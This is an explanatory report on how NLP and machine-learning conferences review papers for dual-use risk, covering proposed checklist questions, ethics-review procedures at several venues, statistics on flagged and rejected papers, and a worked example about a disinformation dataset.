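Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, argued that existing checklists did not cover dual use and proposed eight questions to add to them. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This leaves out much of what ARR includes under the term, such as a translation system that accidentally reproduces gender stereotypes, which A2 covers.

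The proposal drew on a survey of people working in language processing. Of the 48 who completed it in 2022, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Almost a third (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed unlikely to be misused. The sample is small, mostly European and North American, and probably skewed towards people who already cared about the subject, so researchers in general may do even less.

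The first proposed question is whether authors have stated the intended use of what they created, which overlaps with ARR's B3. The next four are whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. Naming these uses makes them harder to overlook than under A2's general wording. But much language technology could help with surveillance in some way, so reviewers could not tell from honest "yes" answers which papers to worry about. Rogers and her co-authors had already addressed the objection that people can misuse anything, even a parser, which analyses the grammar of sentences. They replied that what matters is how easy and likely the misuse is and what would follow from it, none of which the proposed questions cover.

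The last three questions, on prevention, cover whether authors used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution had trained them to think about it, and whether its ethics board had reviewed the work for dual use. ARR has not added these to its checklist. Many authors would have to answer "no" to the last one through no fault of their own because, as Rogers and her co-authors point out, US review boards are discouraged from considering the long-term effects of research.

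## Ethics review of flagged papers and its treatment of dual use

A reviewer who doubts an author's answer about risk, or notices a danger the author missed, can flag the paper for ethics review. At the ACL venues, ICLR, ICML, CVPR and NeurIPS, ethics reviewers only advise, and the program or track chairs make the final decision.

### From flag to decision

At ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewer or area chair who flags a paper must give a reason. ARR's ethics chairs then check whether the paper needs a full ethics review. In *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, Li and Ducel estimate that about 4% of submissions get one. They consider one ethics reviewer per paper enough, while the guidance in ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, written for the 2025 conference, is to assign two where possible. In 2025, ethics chairs aimed to check flagged papers within 48 hours, and program chairs could have as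 little as 48 hours to consider the ethics chairs' recommendations before notifying authors.

Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers describe each issue in terms of ACL's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. They do not check equations or experiments. They should not apply the laws of their own country, because the authors may work in another. For example, a reviewer could ask whether annotators earned a living wage where they live, but should not object that they earned less than the British minimum wage.

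NAACL published an unusually full account of its 2021 ethics review process, which it ran without ARR. Its ethics chairs recruited 38 reviewers from 22 countries. They gave each paper two reviewers, neither from the authors' country, to reduce the risk of repercussions for the reviewers. Each reviewer recommended accepting the paper as it was, accepting it conditionally, or rejecting it on ethical grounds. The ethics chairs then advised the chairs of each track, who made the decision.

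Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, reproduce a letter accepting a paper on the condition that its authors discuss how their technology might fail, whom the failures would harm, and what malicious uses regulators should know about. Most conditions that year were more procedural. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they mainly concerned the treatment of human participants, approval by institutional review boards, and websites' terms of service.

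At ICLR in 2023, the program chairs sorted the flagged papers themselves. They handled plagiarism and other policy matters, and sent ethics reviewers the papers with obvious risks to human participants, possibly offensive language or problems that were hard to settle. They gave priority to papers with an average technical score above 4.5 out of 10. Lower-scoring papers got an ethics review only if the chairs were considering them for acceptance. NAACL reviewed weak papers too, so that their authors could learn from the comments.

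In ICML's 2026 process, ethics reviewers only comment on papers, but the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", whatever its scientific quality. Suspected plagiarism or fraud skips ethics review and goes to the program chairs. At CVPR, an ethics committee assesses flagged papers and advises the program chairs, who expect to reject papers with grave problems only in exceptional circumstances. Reviewers who see a glaring violation should report it to the area chairs and program chairs rather than deal with it themselves.

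NeurIPS (2026) describes its ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The program committee can still reject a paper that grossly violates the Code of Ethics. In past cases, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

### How many papers the reviews affect

ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* collects figures from past ethics chairs to help new ones estimate their workload. The table combines some of these figures with others from ICLR and NeurIPS.

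| Venue | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptances | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 (recommended) | 4 (recommended) |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 in detail | 5 | None reported |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
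| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 (includes minor issues) | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The ACL record mixes recommendations with final decisions, so its rows are not strictly comparable. In 2021, NAACL's ethics chairs recommended 15 conditional acceptances and four rejections, but its program chairs report only seven conditional acceptances, one of which was later rejected. Some of the other papers were rejected on technical grounds. The program chairs may also have counted only the main track, whereas the ethics chairs included industry papers and demonstrations.

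The counts of zero also need to be interpreted carefully. ACL's ethics chairs recommended two rejections in 2021, but both papers were rejected on technical grounds before the process ended. An area chair also rejected a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary review, and the ethics chairs let the decision stand. The ethics chair of EACL 2026 was unsure of that year's figures and had heard only after authors received their results that there were no conditional acceptances.

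At the venues that gave figures, other than EMNLP 2020, fewer than 4% of flagged papers were rejected or recommended for rejection on ethical grounds. EMNLP 2020 had six rejections among 15 papers. Its organisers brought in ethics chairs only after the ordinary reviews, so the chairs probably saw only the most worrying cases.

### False flags and missed papers

Many flagged papers turn out to have no ethical problem. At NeurIPS 2022, reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track but chose no category of concern for 115 of them. The review form had no space for reviewers to explain their flags, and the ethics chairs had to go through those 115 papers by hand. They found no apparent issue in 103.

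Whether a paper gets flagged also depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three papers in common. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Reviewers also missed papers on generating faces or voices, and papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers found these late in the process by searching for keywords.

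For about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue. Bengio and colleagues wanted clearer guidance on what counts as an issue. That would help, but some disagreement is probably unavoidable when reviewers have to guess how others will use a method.

In February 2024, ARR's ethics chairs tried to reduce false flags with *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024). They complained that a huge majority of flags came with no justification or with entries such as "None". They told reviewers not to flag a paper merely because it lacked an ethics section, used human annotators, or had a medical or legal application. Reviewers who had already identified a problem with copyright or consent could ask for a fix in an ordinary review.

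The share of flagged papers that went on to ethics review rose from 14% at ACL 2024 to 59% at ACL 2025. Better flagging could explain this, but so could less strict screening by the 2025 chairs. The chairs found no real issue in 24 of the papers they reviewed and only minor issues in 68.

### Teaching or deterring

NAACL's 2021 ethics chairs argued that punishment would be counterproductive. They did not think that papers divide neatly into ethical and unethical ones, or that any process could catch every bad one. They wanted to improve research practice across the field, so they published guidance a month before the deadline and had reviewers suggest improvements to both the paper and future work. NeurIPS took the same view in 2022, preferring to educate authors about dual use rather than penalise them for technically important research. Another argument for leniency is that reviewers learn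 about many risks from the authors themselves, who may leave them out if they fear rejection.

There is some evidence that authors respond to ethics reviews. At NeurIPS 2021, they replied to 31% of them, and some said they had benefited. All eight conditionally accepted papers were eventually accepted, but their authors had a strong incentive to make the required changes, so their cooperation does not show what they would do in their next project.

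The share of NeurIPS papers flagged for ethics review fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which the ethics chairs saw as a sign of wider learning. But the 2022 figure includes 80 main-track papers flagged without a stated area of concern, and the main track stopped accepting such flags in 2023. Without those papers, the main-track rate rose from about 2.7% to 3.2%. The datasets track supports the chairs' view better, because its rate fell from 25% to 11%, although a change in the kinds of datasets submitted could also explain that drop.

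A review process that almost never rejects papers may give authors little reason to avoid risky projects. They may escape a flag, and if they are flagged they can usually add a discussion. Conferences are much stricter about other rules. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected every paper with confirmed references to publications that did not exist, and these were among its 779 desk rejections. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026 because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using AI in reviews, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

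Automatic rejection is fairer for invented references than for possible future harms, because invented references are much easier to prove. For the same reason, firm penalties are justified for ethical breaches that reviewers can verify, such as using a withdrawn dataset. Li and Ducel recommend that calls for papers warn of rejection on ethical grounds, since this may deter straightforward problems such as not disclosing annotators' pay. For speculative misuse, teaching authors makes more sense than penalizing them, because ethics reviewers cannot reliably agree on what to punish.

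It is largely unknown whether either approach works. Nobody can count the projects that researchers dropped for fear of an ethics review. Dralle and Stock, of the CISPA research centre in Germany, also found little empirical validation of the ethics procedures at computer security conferences, and no explicitly stated goals to judge them against.

### The threshold for dual use

ARR asks its ethics reviewers to look for "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of language research. Its guidelines list dual use as the first type of issue, with examples such as failing to consider how an application might harm people or failing to discuss ways to reduce the harm. A paper that presents a dangerous method can therefore satisfy the reviewer by discussing the danger well.

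Measuring risk against current norms keeps reviewers from objecting to ordinary work, but it also exempts any risk the field has come to accept. If hundreds of papers improve text generators that could write propaganda, another small improvement falls within the norm even if the papers' combined effect is serious. ARR acknowledges that norms evolve, but a reviewer judging one paper can do little to change them.

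The other venues use different tests. At ICLR in 2023, a paper on a model with potential ethical biases, such as a language model or an image generator, stayed with the program chairs if there was "no deployment and no immediate harm" and otherwise went to the ethics committee. ICML has a flag category for inappropriate potential applications and gives weapons as an example. NeurIPS has a category with almost the same name, which reviewers applied to 76 main-track papers in 2023, up from 47 in 2022.

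Suppose researchers collect 40,000 false news stories, label the persuasive techniques in each and release the collection to train a detector. Someone else could use the same stories to train a model that writes disinformation. A reviewer notices this and flags the paper.

At ARR, the flag would probably fail if dual use were its only reason. Alikhani and Prabhakaran use almost the same example, and advise that a dataset on a sensitive topic such as misinformation does not need a full ethics review just because it might have a dual use. They would consider a review justified if the work involved specific marginalised communities or exposed annotators to traumatising material. These reasons concern the people involved in making the dataset, so a review might begin with the annotators' welfare. The ethics reviewer could still raise the generator, but would have to argue that this collection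 adds more risk than other misinformation datasets. Labels showing which techniques worked best on which readers would strengthen that argument.

Under ICLR's 2023 rule, the dataset would most likely stay with the program chairs, because nobody has deployed anything and the harm depends on someone else training a generator. But the rule was written for models, so the chairs could treat the paper as a difficult case for the ethics committee. They would have a clearer reason to do so if the researchers had tested the stories on unsuspecting social media users.

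The reviewer could select ICML's category, which fits the concern most directly, and the ethics review committee would comment on the misuse itself. The exemption for unforeseeable uses would not cover a risk this obvious. The committee could ask for a fuller impact statement or restrictions on who can download the data. It could not reject the paper, and the program chairs would be unlikely to call this an extreme case.

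The paper would have a good chance of acceptance at all three venues, perhaps with an extra paragraph. That may be the right result, because detectors need examples to learn from. But an ethics reviewer would be likely to weigh the benefit of the detector against the risk of the generator only under ICML's procedure.

### Review after the work is finished

Ethics review, like an impact statement, comes too late to change how researchers designed their project. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues found that a better discussion could resolve most complaints about insufficient thought, but that some papers would have required rethinking the research. The one main-track paper that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds in 2021 needed changes that its authors could not realistically have made before the final deadline.

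The NAACL program chairs concluded that oversight belongs with institutional review boards at the design stage, and that universities' legal departments should judge compliance with terms of service. They suggested that ACL set up a standing board for researchers without access to one. The ethics chairs disagreed in part, because they thought a board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while ethics review decides whether a conference should publish it. The program chairs thought these were essentially the same question.

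They are often the same for a study of human participants, but much less often for dual use. US boards are discouraged from weighing long-term effects, so one could approve the disinformation dataset after checking only how the researchers treated their annotators. The program chairs recognised that boards sometimes miss the implications of AI research, and wanted researchers to educate them. Until researchers do so, moving all oversight to the boards would leave misuse largely unexamined.

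Rejection also does little to keep a finding from spreading. ICML lets authors post preprints and give talks about their work during review. ACL has dropped its embargo period for preprints. CVPR forbids authors to discuss a submission with the media before acceptance but allows them to post it on the preprint site arXiv, where anyone can read it, including people looking for a method to misuse.

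ICLR makes papers public as part of its review process. For the 2027 conference, it scheduled the release of reviews for 29 October and decisions for 9 December, with a public discussion in between. Papers withdrawn after the submission deadline stay in a public section of the site, and ICLR will not delete them. Rejected papers also stay online with their reviews. A reviewer who explains in detail how someone could misuse a method may therefore be publishing the explanation. NeurIPS reduces this risk by not publicly labelling flagged papers and by letting authors decide whether to release the ethics reviews of accepted papers.

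ICML publishes original submissions alongside final versions, which creates a similar difficulty. If an ethics reviewer persuades the authors to remove dangerous details, readers can still find them in the original submission. The call for papers mentions no exception for such cases.

Ethics review can still affect anything the authors have not yet released. ARR's guidelines include a model review of a system that could expose people as gay or transgender, rightly or wrongly. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. Others could rebuild the system from the paper, but that takes skill and effort. In security research, warning the affected organisations before publication gives them a chance to fix the weakness. Bengio and colleagues found papers on attacks against systems in public use whose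 authors had not properly informed those organisations.

Restricting release can conflict with other conference rules. CVPR encourages safeguards of this kind, but it expects authors who present a new dataset as a contribution to make it public by the deadline for final versions. The chairs would therefore have to agree to an exception before downloads of the disinformation dataset could be limited to certain people.
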